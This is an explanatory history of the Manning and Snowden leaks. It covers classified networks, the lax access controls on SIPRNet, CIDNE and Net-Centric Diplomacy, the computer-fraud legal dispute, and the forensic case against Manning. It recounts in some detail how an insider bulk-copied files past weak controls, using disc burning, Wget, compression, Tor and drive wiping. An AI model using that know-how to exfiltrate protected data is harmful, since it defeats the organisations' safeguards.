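# The Manning and Snowden Leaks: How Insiders Copied Classified Archives in Bulk

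## The two leaks, the networks and the people

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a 22-year-old intelligence analyst with the US Army in Iraq, copied several hundred thousand classified military and diplomatic records and sent them to WikiLeaks, an organisation that publishes documents from anonymous sources. In 2012 and 2013 Edward Snowden copied a collection that officials believe was larger and passed documents to journalists. He worked in Hawaii for contractors for the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts foreign communications.

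Manning and Snowden were both insiders, people to whom an organisation has given legitimate access to its systems, premises or information. Both carried out bulk exfiltration, which means copying a large body of data, rather than a few chosen items, and taking it outside the organisation. Officials have long leaked secrets to reporters, but usually one document or conversation at a time, whereas Manning fitted the Army's running log of two wars onto one rewritable CD.

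### What they took and who published it

Most of Manning's leak consists of two collections. The first is 251,287 diplomatic cables, the messages that pass between American embassies and the State Department. The second is 482,832 Army reports from Iraq and Afghanistan, mostly short entries that soldiers file when a bomb goes off or a patrol comes under fire. The second total is less exact than it looks, because the usual count for Iraq is 391,832, which leaves 91,000 for Afghanistan, probably a rounded figure. News reports, such as DW's *Bradley Manning handed verdict* (2013), tend to put the whole leak at 700,000 documents.

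The rest was small in volume, though some of it became famous. In *Statement in Support of Providence Inquiry*, Manning (2013) included a video of a 2007 American helicopter attack in Iraq that killed two Reuters employees, assessments of Guantanamo detainees, and an Army counter-intelligence report on WikiLeaks. WikiLeaks released the video on 5 April 2010. It published the Afghan reports that July, the Iraqi ones in October and the first cables in November, with newspapers including the *Guardian* and the *New York Times* working from advance copies.

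No comparable public count exists for Snowden. The usual figure of 1.5 million documents is an official estimate of how many he removed from NSA networks, not how many he gave to anyone or how many were published. His contacts were Glenn Greenwald, who wrote for the *Guardian*, the filmmaker Laura Poitras, and Barton Gellman of the *Washington Post*. According to CNN's *Edward Snowden Fast Facts* (2026), the *Guardian* published the first story on 5 June 2013, about a secret court order that required the telephone company Verizon to hand over the call records of millions of Americans. A day later both papers described PRISM, a programme through which the NSA obtained e-mails, photographs and other material from Microsoft, Google, Apple and other internet companies.

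### Clearances, networks and secured rooms

The US government classifies secrets at three levels according to the harm that disclosure could do to national security: Confidential (damage), Secret (serious damage) and Top Secret (exceptionally grave damage). A security clearance is an official finding that the government may trust a person with information up to a stated level. On paper, the need-to-know rule further limits cleared people to the information their duties require.

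Classified files sit on networks that the government keeps apart from the public internet. SIPRNet (the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network) carries information classified up to Secret, and Manning used it every day. The intelligence agencies share a Top Secret network, JWICS (the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System), and the NSA has its own internal network, NSANet. Snowden's documents came from NSANet and JWICS.

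Staff may handle highly classified information only inside a secured room or building called a SCIF ("sensitive compartmented information facility"). Manning's unit had a temporary SCIF in Iraq.

Much of this work falls to contractors, employees of private companies who hold the same clearances as civil servants and often sit beside them. Any network also has privileged users, such as systems administrators, whose accounts can configure systems or reach other users' files. Snowden was a contractor throughout his time in Hawaii and worked as a systems administrator for the first year. Manning was a soldier with an ordinary analyst's account.

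### The two people

Manning began active duty in October 2007, hoping for experience and help with the cost of college. Injuries stretched her basic training from ten weeks to six months. She then trained as an intelligence analyst, joined a brigade of the 10th Mountain Division at Fort Drum, New York, and deployed with it to eastern Baghdad. Manning explained that her job was to turn reports from many sources into maps, charts and assessments for the brigade's commanders.

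Court papers and most news reports up to the summer of 2013 call her Bradley Manning and use male pronouns. *US v Pfc. Manning, Pfc. Manning’s Statement for the Providence Inquiry* (O’Brien, 2013) records that Manning asked for this during the proceedings. In a letter released on 22 August 2013, the day after her sentencing, she announced that she was a woman and wanted to be called Chelsea from then on. Titles of older documents keep the former name.

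Snowden's career was more varied. The fullest official account is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016). *Congressional Snowden Report* (Atkinson, 2016) reproduced much of its text for a mailing list of security professionals. Snowden left high school in his second year and spent five months in the Army Reserve in 2004. In 2005 a University of Maryland language centre sponsored him for a Top Secret clearance, and he worked at its reception desk as a security specialist. After working for a time as a contractor, he joined the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in August 2006 as an entry-level communications technician.

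Snowden resigned from the CIA in April 2009 and went to work on NSA computer systems for Perot Systems, which Dell bought that year. He moved to Hawaii under Dell's contract at the end of March 2012. A year later he joined another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, where he worked for less than three months as an analyst of foreign computer networks. The job gave him access to more documents.

### Timeline

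The dates for Manning's copying come from her statement, and most of the dates for Snowden, up to his asylum in Russia, come from the House review and CNN.

| Date | Case | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2 October 2007 | Manning | Enters active duty |
| Late December 2009 to early January 2010 | Manning | Downloads the Iraq and Afghanistan reports |
| 8 January 2010 | Manning | Carries a disc of the reports out of the SCIF |
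| 3 February 2010 | Manning | Sends the reports to WikiLeaks while on leave in Maryland |
| 28 March to 9 April 2010 | Manning | Downloads the diplomatic cables |
| 5 April 2010 | Manning | WikiLeaks releases the helicopter video |
| 10 April 2010 | Manning | Takes the cables to her living quarters, from which she uploads them |
| 8 May 2010 | Manning | Loses her place in the SCIF after an altercation |
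| Late May 2010 | Manning | The Army arrests her in Iraq |
| July to November 2010 | Manning | WikiLeaks publishes the war reports and begins on the cables |
| End of March 2012 | Snowden | Moves to Hawaii as a Dell systems administrator |
| 12 July 2012 | Snowden | Starts mass downloading, by the House committee's account |
| December 2012 to January 2013 | Snowden | Contacts Greenwald, then Poitras |
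| 28 February 2013 | Manning | Pleads guilty to ten offences and reads her statement in court |
| Late March 2013 | Snowden | Joins Booz Allen Hamilton |
| 19 or 20 May 2013 | Snowden | Leaves for Hong Kong |
| 5 June 2013 | Snowden | The *Guardian* publishes the first story |
| 9 June 2013 | Snowden | The newspapers name him as their source |
| 14 June 2013 | Snowden | Prosecutors file charges, which become public on 21 June |
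| 23 June 2013 | Snowden | Flies from Hong Kong to Moscow |
| 30 July 2013 | Manning | Verdict |
| 1 August 2013 | Snowden | Russia grants him asylum |
| 21 August 2013 | Manning | Sentence of 35 years |
| 17 January 2017 | Manning | President Obama commutes the sentence; she leaves prison on 17 May |
| September 2022 | Snowden | President Putin grants him Russian citizenship |

The two cases overlapped in the summer of 2013. Manning's trial opened on 3 June, two days before the first Snowden story, and the verdict came two days before Snowden left the Moscow airport. But if the committee's date is right, Snowden began copying files a little over two years after the Army arrested Manning, so the government had that time to learn from the first case.

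(The uncertainty over 19 or 20 May is trivial. The committee's dates imply the 19th and CNN gives the 20th, and since a flight from Hawaii to Hong Kong crosses the date line, both may be right.)

### Charges, verdicts and what happened afterwards

Manning faced a court-martial on 22 counts, which the military calls specifications. She pleaded guilty to ten offences, nine of them lesser versions of what prosecutors had charged, and not guilty to the other 12 counts. Prosecutors can still pursue a greater offence after a guilty plea to a lesser one, and they went to trial on almost everything. She chose to have a judge, Colonel Denise Lind, decide the case without a jury.

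The most serious charge was aiding the enemy, which carried a possible sentence of life without parole. Prosecutors argued that an analyst with Manning's training must have known that the material she leaked was likely to reach al-Qaeda. Lind rejected the argument and acquitted her, as the Brennan Center (2013), a legal policy institute, reported. She also found that Manning had reason to believe the disclosures could harm the United States, even if harm was not the aim. The Rockland County Times' *Bradley Manning Convicted of Some Charges, Acquitted of Aiding the Enemy* (2013) lists convictions on five counts of espionage, five of theft, one of computer fraud and several military infractions.

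Press reports count Manning's convictions differently but describe the same verdict, with acquittals on two counts. The Army News Service's *Manning guilty of 20 specifications, but not 'aiding enemy'* (2013) gives 20 convictions. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Manning guilty on many charges, not most serious* gives 19 of 21, plus an earlier guilty plea over a cable about Iceland.

Manning's lawyer put the maximum sentence at 136 years. Judge Lind sentenced her to 35 years and a dishonourable discharge. Obama commuted the sentence in January 2017 but left the convictions in place, and Manning was released that May after nearly seven years in custody.

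Snowden has never stood trial. Federal prosecutors in Virginia charged him with theft of government property and two counts under the Espionage Act, in a complaint that became public on his thirtieth birthday. The Act, passed in 1917, covers people who give defence secrets to the press as well as people who spy for a foreign state. Fakti.bg's *Edward Snowdens lawyer* notes that each Espionage Act count carries up to ten years in prison. The theft charge carries the same maximum.

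By then Snowden was in Hong Kong, and two days later he flew to Moscow. He spent more than five weeks in the airport before Russia granted him asylum. He received a Russian passport and took the oath of citizenship on 2 December 2022. According to Lenta.ru's *Адвокат рассказал о получении российского гражданства женой и детьми Сноудена* (2026), he was still living in Moscow at the end of October 2026, and his wife and children were applying for citizenship through the ordinary procedure. That news comes from his Russian lawyer through the state news agency TASS, as does most information about his life there.

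### How far to trust the two main accounts

Manning made her statement for a providence inquiry, the hearing at which a military judge checks that the facts support a guilty plea before accepting it. She wrote it in confinement, nearly three years after the events. It is good evidence of what she copied, when, and with which programs, because she was admitting crimes to a court and investigators had already examined her computers. It is less reliable on how harmless the material was. Manning maintained that the Army reports lost most of their sensitivity within 72 hours, and that she was "absolutely certain" nothing she leaked could harm the country, except the cables, about which she was less sure. She may well have believed this, but the same judge was going to sentence her, and prosecutors do not cross-examine in a providence inquiry.

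One part of Manning's chronology was tested at trial. Prosecutors claimed that she had leaked a video of an air strike in Afghanistan as early as the end of 2009, within weeks of reaching Iraq. She said that she had found it only in late March 2010. This was the second count on which Lind acquitted her. The government had failed to prove its date, though the acquittal does not prove that Manning's was correct.

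The wording of Manning's statement is well documented. The journalist Alexa O'Brien published a transcript from the courtroom, the Army released an official text with names blacked out, and a recording leaked the next day. The official record of the wider trial, however, appeared only seven months after the trial ended, and O'Brien describes it as incomplete.

The House review has a different problem, its reliance on indirect accounts. The House Intelligence Committee's *Executive Summary of Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) explains that its staff did not interview Snowden, his co-workers and supervisors, or anyone the Justice Department had marked as a possible trial witness. They instead interviewed intelligence officials who had read reports of interviews with those co-workers and supervisors. A colleague's remark about Snowden's character therefore reached the committee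 third-hand, and heavy redactions make it hard for outsiders to check the rest.

Members of both parties adopted the review unanimously, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Committee Approves Snowden Report* (2016). The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) reported that Snowden rejected its conclusions, and an article from The Century Foundation, a think tank, called the summary "aggressively dishonest". These critics have a stake too, since Greenwald and Poitras helped found The Intercept and Gellman wrote the Century Foundation article.

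Comparing the summary with the full review gives the critics some support. In the summary, the committee states flatly that Snowden never obtained a high school equivalency diploma. In the full text, which Atkinson reproduced, it says only that it found no sign of one, and it acknowledges in a footnote that an associate of Snowden's says he has seen official records of it. The committee also writes in the summary that an NSA manager reprimanded Snowden two weeks before the mass downloading began. The reprimand e-mail dates from 22 June 2012, and the committee dates the start of the downloading to 12 July, nearly three weeks later. Neither slip matters much, but both make Snowden look worse, and the summary is the part that most people have read.

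So it makes sense to rely on the review where it cites NSA records or quotes e-mails, but to be wary where it repeats what colleagues thought of Snowden. Even the records are open to dispute. Snowden has said that the July 2012 downloads were part of a job moving documents from Maryland to Hawaii, according to emptywheel (2016), a national security blog hostile to the review. The committee accepted that his duties included transferring large numbers of files between servers. A log showing a great many downloads on 12 July would therefore be consistent with either that job or unauthorized copying.

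## Who could read what: access rights on the classified networks

Manning could open both the war reports and the diplomatic cables with an ordinary analyst's account, and so could many other users. Takai and Ferguson (2011), in *Joint Statement for the Record*, wrote that SIPRNet had between 400,000 and 500,000 Defense Department users at about 2,000 locations. Teresa Takai, the department's chief information officer, and Thomas Ferguson, a senior intelligence official, were explaining the leak to the Senate. They wrote that one major cause was the amount of data on the network "with little or no access controls".

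Every SIPRNet user needed a Secret clearance, but the network otherwise worked much like the public internet. The owner of each site decided who could open it. Some owners set passwords, which took a lot of work to manage for thousands of people, and others left their sites open to anyone logged on to the network.

### From need to know to need to share

Much of this openness was deliberate. The Defense Department built SIPRNet in the mid-1990s, but the pressure to fill it with other agencies' files grew after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In its 2004 report, the 9/11 Commission found that American agencies had held scattered facts about the plot and had failed to put them together. It blamed a "need-to-know" culture in which officials faced no penalty for withholding information, and it recommended incentives for sharing.

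Washington Technology's *Commission calls for decentralized intelligence network* (2004) describes the commissioners' plan for agencies to keep their own databases but let other agencies search them. The commissioners also wanted writers of intelligence reports to separate the facts from the sources and methods behind them, so that the facts could be shared more widely.

Their design put controls on the data itself rather than on entry to the network, so that not every user could open every file. Congress took up the idea in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which called for "role-based access", meaning that a person's job determines which files they can open. Senator Joseph Lieberman, who wrote the Act with Senator Susan Collins, acknowledged at a hearing of the Senate's homeland security committee on 10 March 2011 that the government had not made enough progress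 on role-based access. The committee published the transcript as *Information Sharing in the Era of WikiLeaks* (2012). SIPRNet gave users shared access to files years before it had these controls.

### CIDNE: the combat reports

Manning copied the war reports from the Combined Information Data Network Exchange (CIDNE), the system in which units in Iraq and Afghanistan filed most of their operational reports. Each war had its own database. By Manning's account, the two databases held millions of records of more than a hundred types, including reports from informants, and thousands of soldiers, civilians and contractors used them.

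Patrick Hoeffel, a software engineer who developed CIDNE, described its access rules in *Stipulation of Expected Testimony, Mr. Patrick Hoeffel* (2013), a statement that both sides at Manning's trial accepted. Users could reach the system from seven classified networks. Servers in each war zone constantly copied their contents to Tampa, Florida, to make the data available "as broadly as possible". In 2009 and 2010, anyone on those networks could register without approval or browse as a guest.

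CIDNE users needed a unit administrator's permission to file a report but not to read one. The system recorded who created each report but not who read it. Its designers seem to have worried more about the quality of reports than about who read them.

It is hard to say how much a stricter system would have kept from Manning, who needed the Iraq reports for her daily work. She had also used the Afghan reports at Fort Drum, when her brigade expected to go to Afghanistan. Lieberman presumed that role-based access would have prevented her from reaching so much information, or perhaps any, but this looks too hopeful for the war reports. Takai and Ferguson accepted that such controls might keep a financial analyst out of intelligence files, but said a general intelligence analyst would still need "enormous amounts of data".

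### Net-Centric Diplomacy: the cables

Most of the cables, by contrast, had nothing to do with Iraq. They reached SIPRNet through a State Department web portal called Net-Centric Diplomacy. Charlie Wisecarver, the department's former chief technology officer, said at Manning's trial that the Defense Department led the project, which began in 2003 as Horizontal Fusion and was renamed Net-Centric Diplomacy three years later, Courthouse News reported. The Foreign Service Journal (2011) dates the database to 2006, presumably because of the new name. The project was therefore under way before the 9/11 Commission published its recommendations.

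A caption on each cable determined whether it went into the portal. SIPDIS, short for "SIPRNet Distribution", released a cable to everyone on the network. Other captions narrowed the audience. The strictest, NODIS ("no distribution"), limited a message to its authorised recipients. According to State Department guidance that Manning found on a public website, a SIPDIS cable could not also carry a caption limiting its distribution. O'Brien's *Transcript* records a 2012 hearing at which Marguerite Coffey, who had supervised the team that reviewed the department's information security after the leak, confirmed that SIPDIS cables could go outside the department and said she knew of no password on the portal.

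Manning's lawyers claimed that at least a million government employees could open the cables, but Wisecarver could confirm access only for the 20,000 at the State Department. A million seems high compared with the Defense Department's figure for SIPRNet, though other agencies also used the network.

Manning argued that publication would do no damage because all the cables were marked SIPDIS and most were unclassified. But a decision to show a document to several hundred thousand cleared people, all of whom have promised to keep it secret, is not a decision to publish it. Some drafters may also have used the caption too freely. Kennedy (2011), in *Information Sharing in the Era of WikiLeaks*, called for better training in the choice of captions. (Patrick Kennedy was the State Department's under secretary for management.)

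In late December 2009, someone on the intelligence staff of Manning's brigade, whose name the Army blacked out, e-mailed the section a link to the portal. The sender instructed analysts to look at the cables and use them in their work. Manning read nearly every cable on Iraq and then others that interested her.

At the hearing, Collins asked how a private could see cables on countries unrelated to his or her work. Kennedy replied that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies had asked for the cables and had paid for the system. The State Department sent its reporting to more than 65 agencies. It did not think it could safely decide which private or lieutenant in each agency should receive which cable, so it left that decision to the receiving agency.

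But the Defense Department had not made the decision either. It wanted troops in the war zones to be able to reach any database on SIPRNet quickly, and it relied on their clearances and background checks. "We took a risk," Ferguson told Collins. Both departments had understandable reasons, but as a result nobody applied the need-to-know rule to the cables.

### The case for broad sharing

Lieberman and Collins were angry about the leak, but neither wanted to undo the sharing. They cited two recent failures to share information. An FBI-led task force had not told the Army about Major Nidal Hasan's communications with a terrorist suspect before Hasan killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. The same year, a warning about Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab reached an American embassy in Africa but did not reach the National Counterterrorism Center in time to put him on the no-fly list, and he boarded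 an airliner with a bomb. The Markle Task Force, a private group whose ideas had shaped the 9/11 Commission's design, also told the senators that the leaks were no reason to share less.

These are strong reasons to pass a specific warning to an agency that can act on it, but weaker reasons to give half a million people a searchable archive of cables from embassies all over the world. Still, the archive was of some use. Manning noticed that the headquarters above her brigade cited cables in its assessments. The need-to-know rule is also hard for analysts to apply, because they often cannot tell whether they need a document until they have read it.

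When WikiLeaks began publishing the cables in November 2010, the State Department cut the portal off from SIPRNet but kept it on JWICS, the smaller Top Secret network. Kennedy maintained that other agencies still received as much reporting as before, because the portal had never been the main route. The department had posted some 250,000 cables there while sending out 2.4 million by other means. It was considering a searchable index that would show only details such as a cable's subject line, with readers requesting the full text through their own agency. Analysts could still have found cables they had not known about, but they could not have downloaded the whole collection from one place.

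### Why an administrator can read almost everything

Snowden's access in his first year in Hawaii came instead from his job as a systems administrator. Administrators install software, repair faults, make backups and set other users' permissions. On an ordinary server, they do this with an account that lets them open any file or give themselves permission to open it. They can therefore read documents without a need to know what is in them. Snowden worked for a contractor, but this made little difference because contractors need the same powers as civil servants to maintain a server.

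Role-based access does not solve this problem, since the administrator's role covers the whole server. An organisation can encrypt files with keys that its administrators do not hold, or split their powers among several people, but both measures make maintenance slower and faults harder to fix. Having fewer administrators also helps. However, when the NSA later tried to reduce its number of privileged users, it struggled to work out how many it had.

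### Access, purpose and method

An account's ability to open a file shows that its holder has authorised access, but not whether the holder is opening it for work (authorised purpose) or with approved tools (authorised method).

Manning was fully within the rules when she read cables on Iraq for her assessments. It is less clear whether her searches for cables on Iceland were, because she used the portal in the normal way but was following up a topic from a WikiLeaks chat room. CounterPunch's *The Programs Manning Used Weren't Prohibited* (2013) reported testimony from a trial witness, Madaras, that no rule stopped analysts from exploring SIPRNet for other regions. When she copied the cables for WikiLeaks, she still had access but no authorised purpose. Her method was disputed because she used Wget, a free program that fetches files from web servers automatically.

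The computer-fraud charge against Manning centred on Wget. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, covers people who access a computer without authorisation and people who "exceed authorized access". It defines the latter as using authorised access to obtain information that the user "is not entitled so to obtain". Prosecutors also had to prove that the information was protected for reasons of national defence or foreign relations, and that Manning wilfully kept it or passed it on.

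Federal appeals courts disagreed about how broadly to read this language, and the Army Court of Criminal Appeals reviewed the disagreement in *United States v. Manning* (2018). Under the broad reading, a person commits the crime by using permitted access for an improper purpose. A Social Security employee who looked up 17 people's records for private reasons lost his appeal on that basis. Under the narrow reading, motive is irrelevant, and the user must have obtained the information by unauthorised means, such as bypassing a control or misusing a password.

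The narrow reading was awkward for the prosecution because Manning's account could already open the cables. In *Renewed Motion to Dismiss for Failure to State an Offense* (2012), her lawyers attacked the government's "newly articulated theory", which relied on Wget. To get her SIPRNet account, Manning had accepted a policy that banned unauthorised software. Florinda White, who managed the approved software for Army intelligence computers, stated in *Stipulation of Expected Testimony, Ms. Florinda White* (2013) that to her knowledge nobody had ever authorised Wget for them or asked to. She could not say whether her programme would have approved it. The defence replied that Wget was a common tool. A State Department official who examined the firewall logs found no evidence that Manning had defeated the firewall.

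Judge Lind found the Act ambiguous and adopted the narrow reading, which favored Manning. She disregarded Manning's purpose and the fact that the cables went to WikiLeaks. She still convicted Manning, because the way Manning obtained the cables broke the policy.

The Army court upheld the conviction in May 2018. Senior Judge Campanella's opinion relied on the word "so" in the definition, which the court read as "in that manner". On that reading, a user who is allowed to see information still breaks the law by obtaining it in a way the rules forbid, even if no technical barrier prevents it. Wget had contacted the server directly instead of going through the portal's pages. If Manning had clicked through those pages for each of the 75 cables on which the charge depended, the court wrote, "this would present a different issue".

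That concession is uncomfortable because it implies that Manning could have taken the same cables from the same server without the unreviewed program, sent them to the same people, and perhaps committed no computer fraud. NACDL's *United States v. Manning* (2016), a brief from an association of criminal defence lawyers, had argued that a written rule about the manner of access is a rule about use. EFF, a digital-rights group, feared that treating violations of such rules as computer fraud could make criminals of journalists and researchers who collect public web pages automatically. The Army had some reason for concern, since an unreviewed program can bring malware onto a classified network. That risk is a reason to discipline a soldier for installing one, but doing so is not obviously hacking.

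The Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States* settled the main disagreement. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use. The Court ruled for him by six votes to three. The majority held that a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files, folders or databases, and not merely by having an improper purpose.

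This holding did not undercut Judge Lind's ruling, which had already set purpose aside. The Court's reading of "so" is a greater threat to the conviction. The government had argued that the word covered the manner or circumstances in which a user obtained information, a view close to the Army court's. The majority took it to mean only through a computer that the user is authorized to access. On that reading, Manning was entitled to obtain the cables, and using Wget only made downloading them faster.

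Prosecutors could still argue that the server was off limits except through the portal's pages, because the Court left open whether written policies can put information off limits or only technical barriers can. That argument seems weak, since both routes led to the same files. Even if it failed, Manning's convictions for espionage and theft would stand, because they rest on other laws.

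## How Manning copied files from SIPRNet in Iraq

Manning's brigade was headquartered at Contingency Operating Station Hammer. The intelligence section worked there in a temporary SCIF, an open room full of computers with a smaller room at the side. Manning shared a workstation with another analyst, Sergeant Chad Madaras, who worked the opposite twelve-hour shift. Manning worked nights until late in the deployment.

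Her statement describes how she took the files out of that room. Much of it can be compared with testimony from the Army's December 2011 hearing on whether to court-martial her. The witnesses included soldiers from the brigade and the examiners who had searched her computers. O'Brien edited unofficial transcripts of the hearing from an anonymous journalist's notes. The transcripts have gaps, so some of the wording and figures may be slightly off.

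### Unreliable laptops and rewritable discs

The analysts' laptops ran hot, filled with dust and crashed. Allen Milliman, the contractor who repaired them, testified that he worked on at least one every day. The SIPRNet connection was slow and sometimes failed. Manning had learned at Fort Drum to keep several copies of her work. In Iraq she kept them on paper, on each laptop she used, on a shared network drive called the T-Drive and, for the largest files, on rewritable CDs. She labelled the discs and left them in the SCIF's conference room or beside her workstation, where colleagues could use them.

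Discs were the obvious removable storage for anyone in the room. David Shaver, an Army computer-crime investigator, found that both of Manning's work laptops had disabled USB ports but also had disc-burning software. The brigade needed discs to share information with the Iraqis. Captain Casey Fulton, one of its intelligence officers, testified that soldiers were not allowed to burn them for anything else. If she was right, Manning's backup discs already broke a rule, though nobody seems to have objected to them.

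Captain Thomas Cherepko, who ran the brigade's networks, testified that no technical barrier stopped a soldier from burning classified files to a disc. The only safeguard was trusting soldiers not to do it. According to WL Central's *Summary of PFC Bradley Manning’s Pre-Trial Hearing, Dec 16-18* (2011), Captain Steven Lim, Manning's superior officer in the SCIF, said that soldiers could bring in their own music CDs and that the unit had no system for detecting whether classified information left the building.

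### The war reports

At first Manning saved only the incident reports from her brigade's area, but then she decided it would be easier to save every report. In late December 2009 she began exporting the Iraq reports from CIDNE, a month's worth at a time, while she worked on other tasks. She then did the same with the Afghan reports. Each set took about a week.

To fit all the files onto one disc, she compressed them with WinRAR, a free program she had downloaded on an unclassified computer and transferred to her SIPRNet laptop on a CD. She kept the accurately labeled disc in the conference room and occasionally updated it with the latest reports.

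Exporting records from the databases was part of Manning's job. Fulton often asked her to pull incident reports and sort them in spreadsheets, and described her as good at finding and compiling data. But Fulton saw no work-related reason to copy the whole Afghan database, since the brigade was in Iraq.

On 8 January 2010 Manning took the disc from the conference room, put it in the cargo pocket of her uniform and walked out with it at the end of her shift. She copied the contents to her own laptop in her living quarters. At the start of her next shift she put the disc back, so nobody would have found it missing.

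Manning maintained that she had made the disc only as a backup and decided to leak it later. If so, she changed her mind within days, since Shaver found that the Iraq file dated from 5 January, the Afghan file from 8 January and a covering note from 9 January. In the note, which she said she had drafted for the *Washington Post*, she called the reports "possibly one of the more significant documents of our time".

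The examiners also found a text file, dated 30 November 2009, with contact details for Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks. The file predates the downloads but proves little, because Manning acknowledged that she had been researching WikiLeaks since late November. Her explanation that she copied the reports as backups is convincing for the Iraq reports, which she used every day, but less so for the Afghan ones.

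Manning flew home on leave on 23 January with the reports on a memory card for her camera. Two days later she erased her laptop's hard drive, according to Mark Johnson, a contractor who examined it for the Army. The card held an encrypted file of the reports, created on the evening of 30 January. On 31 January she started overwriting the laptop's free space, which would have destroyed the remains of deleted files, but she probably cancelled the process before it finished.

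After failing to interest two newspapers, Manning uploaded the reports to WikiLeaks on 3 February. She used its public submission form and connected through Tor, which hides a user's location by relaying traffic through other computers. O'Brien records her telling Judge Lind that her aunt's house in Maryland had lost its internet connection in a blizzard, and that she thought she had used a Barnes & Noble bookshop in or near Rockville. Her written statement gives the impression that she uploaded the reports from the house. The lawyers amended two of the charges to include Rockville.

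### A cable, a video and the Guantanamo files

Manning returned to Iraq on 11 February without knowing whether WikiLeaks had received anything. Three days later she found a cable of just over two pages from the American embassy in Reykjavik about Iceland's dispute with Britain and the Netherlands over its failed banks. She thought the two larger countries were bullying Iceland. On 15 February she burned the cable to a disc, took the disc to her quarters and uploaded the cable to WikiLeaks, which published it within hours. She concluded that WikiLeaks must have received the war reports too.

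She had burned the helicopter video to a disc the same day, along with Army documents on the rules of engagement. Other analysts in the SCIF had found the video on the T-Drive and argued about whether the crew had broken the rules, and Fulton first saw it playing on another soldier's work computer. Manning had planned to give it to Reuters in London after her tour, but she changed her mind because WikiLeaks had published the cable so quickly. She uploaded the video around 21 February.

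By March Manning was chatting almost daily with a contact at WikiLeaks whom she called Nathaniel Frank. She could now also send files over an encrypted connection to a folder on a WikiLeaks server. After officers dismissed her concerns about 15 people whom the Iraqi police had detained over a pamphlet, she used the connection on 5 March to send documents about the case. WikiLeaks did not publish the documents.

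On 7 March she asked her contact whether the Guantanamo detainee assessments would be useful to anyone. He thought they had no political significance but had historical value and might help the detainees' lawyers. She then gave Wget a list of links, and it downloaded the assessments one after another. She uploaded them the next day, along with the Army's report about WikiLeaks. On 22 March she sent two classified memoranda from an intelligence agency that she did not name in open court.

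Manning insisted that nobody at WikiLeaks had pressed her for material and that she made the decisions herself. Her account of the chat on 7 March is consistent with that, since she was the one who raised the subject of the assessments. But her contact's answer evidently helped her decide to download them.

### The cables

Manning started downloading the diplomatic cables on 28 March and finished on 9 April. She ran several copies of Wget in the background during her shifts. (In court she also gave 22 March as the starting date, apparently a slip, because the heavy traffic began on the 28th.)

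WikiLeaks obtained 251,287 cables. Copying them over 13 days meant averaging about 19,300 a day, or 13 a minute if the program ran continuously. A person opening and saving one cable every ten seconds would have needed 29 days without a break.

The downloading was much more uneven than that average suggests. Shaver obtained traffic figures from Centaur, a monitoring system that records which computers on the network connect to each other and how much data passes between them. O'Brien's transcript of Shaver's testimony includes these figures and connection counts from a firewall log.

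| Date in 2010 | Data between Manning's work laptops and the State Department's server | Connections to the server |
|---|---|---|
| 28 March | 1,299 MB | 52,135 |
| 29 March | 2,236 MB | not given |
| 30 March | 2,677 MB | not given |
| 31 March | 2,217 MB | 77,573 |
| 1 April | 1,399 MB | 57,274 |
| 5 April | not given | 78,738 |
| 8 April | not given | 73,091 |
| 9 April | not given | 95,057 |

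The five days from 28 March to 1 April had the highest data volumes, about 9.8 GB in all. If most of the cables were copied in those days, Wget was downloading up to 35 a minute. The number of connections stayed high until 9 April. Wget may have been downloading files it had missed, but the testimony does not establish the reason.

Manning saved the cables to a CD and took it to her quarters on 10 April. She sorted and compressed them on her own laptop and uploaded them to the WikiLeaks folder. Around the same time, she copied the videos of the Afghan air strike that later featured in her trial, along with the Army's investigation of it. She remembered finding these files in late March, but Shaver testified that, according to logs from the military server that held them, one presentation was downloaded only once, on 10 April. She did not use Tor for this upload.

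Manning copied more cables on 3 May, this time from March and April. The new file became corrupted during the transfer. She intended to make another copy, but on 8 May she lost her position in the SCIF, which ended her access.

### What investigators found

Deleting a file normally removes only the computer's reference to it. The contents stay on the drive until new data overwrites them, and forensic examiners can often recover them. Much of the evidence against Manning came from data recovered this way.

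Shaver found signs of large-scale copying on Manning's two work laptops. The Associated Press (2011) reported his testimony that one held more than 10,000 cables and that someone had used it to streamline the downloading. He recovered more than 100,000 deleted cables in a single table from the other laptop, which Manning shared with Madaras. Each line of the table contained a cable's number, date and classification, followed by its encoded text.

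Shaver conceded to Manning's lawyers that he could not date the deleted table or link it to a particular user's account, that other people had accounts on the machines, and that nothing on the work laptops proved the cables had gone anywhere. He also conceded that the about 10,000 cables in the damaged file from May did not match any that WikiLeaks had published. *Day 4 of Bradley Manning’s pre-trial hearing*, a set of courtroom notes, records his explanation that the file was partly corrupt and that he had needed forensic tools to open it.

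Those points would have mattered more if the Army had found only the work laptops, but Manning's own laptop connected them to WikiLeaks. The disc-burning software on the work machines named each disc after the date and time it was burned, and Johnson found the same disc names among the deleted data on her laptop. The earliest was from 15 February, which fits with her having wiped the drive in January. He also recovered about 16,000 cables, a short program that converted cables from web pages into a table, and messages confirming completed uploads to WikiLeaks.

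Manning's encryption gave her little protection because she had used the same password for her encrypted e-mail as for logging in to the laptop. Once Johnson had the password, he was able to read the messages. Shaver tried it on the memory card, where it opened the file containing the war reports. He compared the reports line by line with what WikiLeaks had published and concluded that the file was the source.

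The defence questioned how the card had reached investigators and suggested that it had been shipped from Iraq. Shaver did not know who had handled it. Manning later told the court that she had left it in a camera case at her aunt's house.

Johnson also recovered 14 to 16 pages of chats between Manning and the contact she called Nathaniel Frank. The same account had at one time been labeled "Julian Assange" on her laptop. The label is evidence of whom Manning believed she was talking to, but because it was in her own address book, it cannot prove who was typing. Manning said she thought he was someone important at WikiLeaks and that they never exchanged identifying details.

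### Which steps broke the rules

Much of the cross-examination concerned how other soldiers in the SCIF used computers meant for secret intelligence. They listened to music, watched films and played games on them, and kept much of this material on the T-Drive. Cherepko deleted music when he found it there, but it kept reappearing, and he could not recall anyone being punished.

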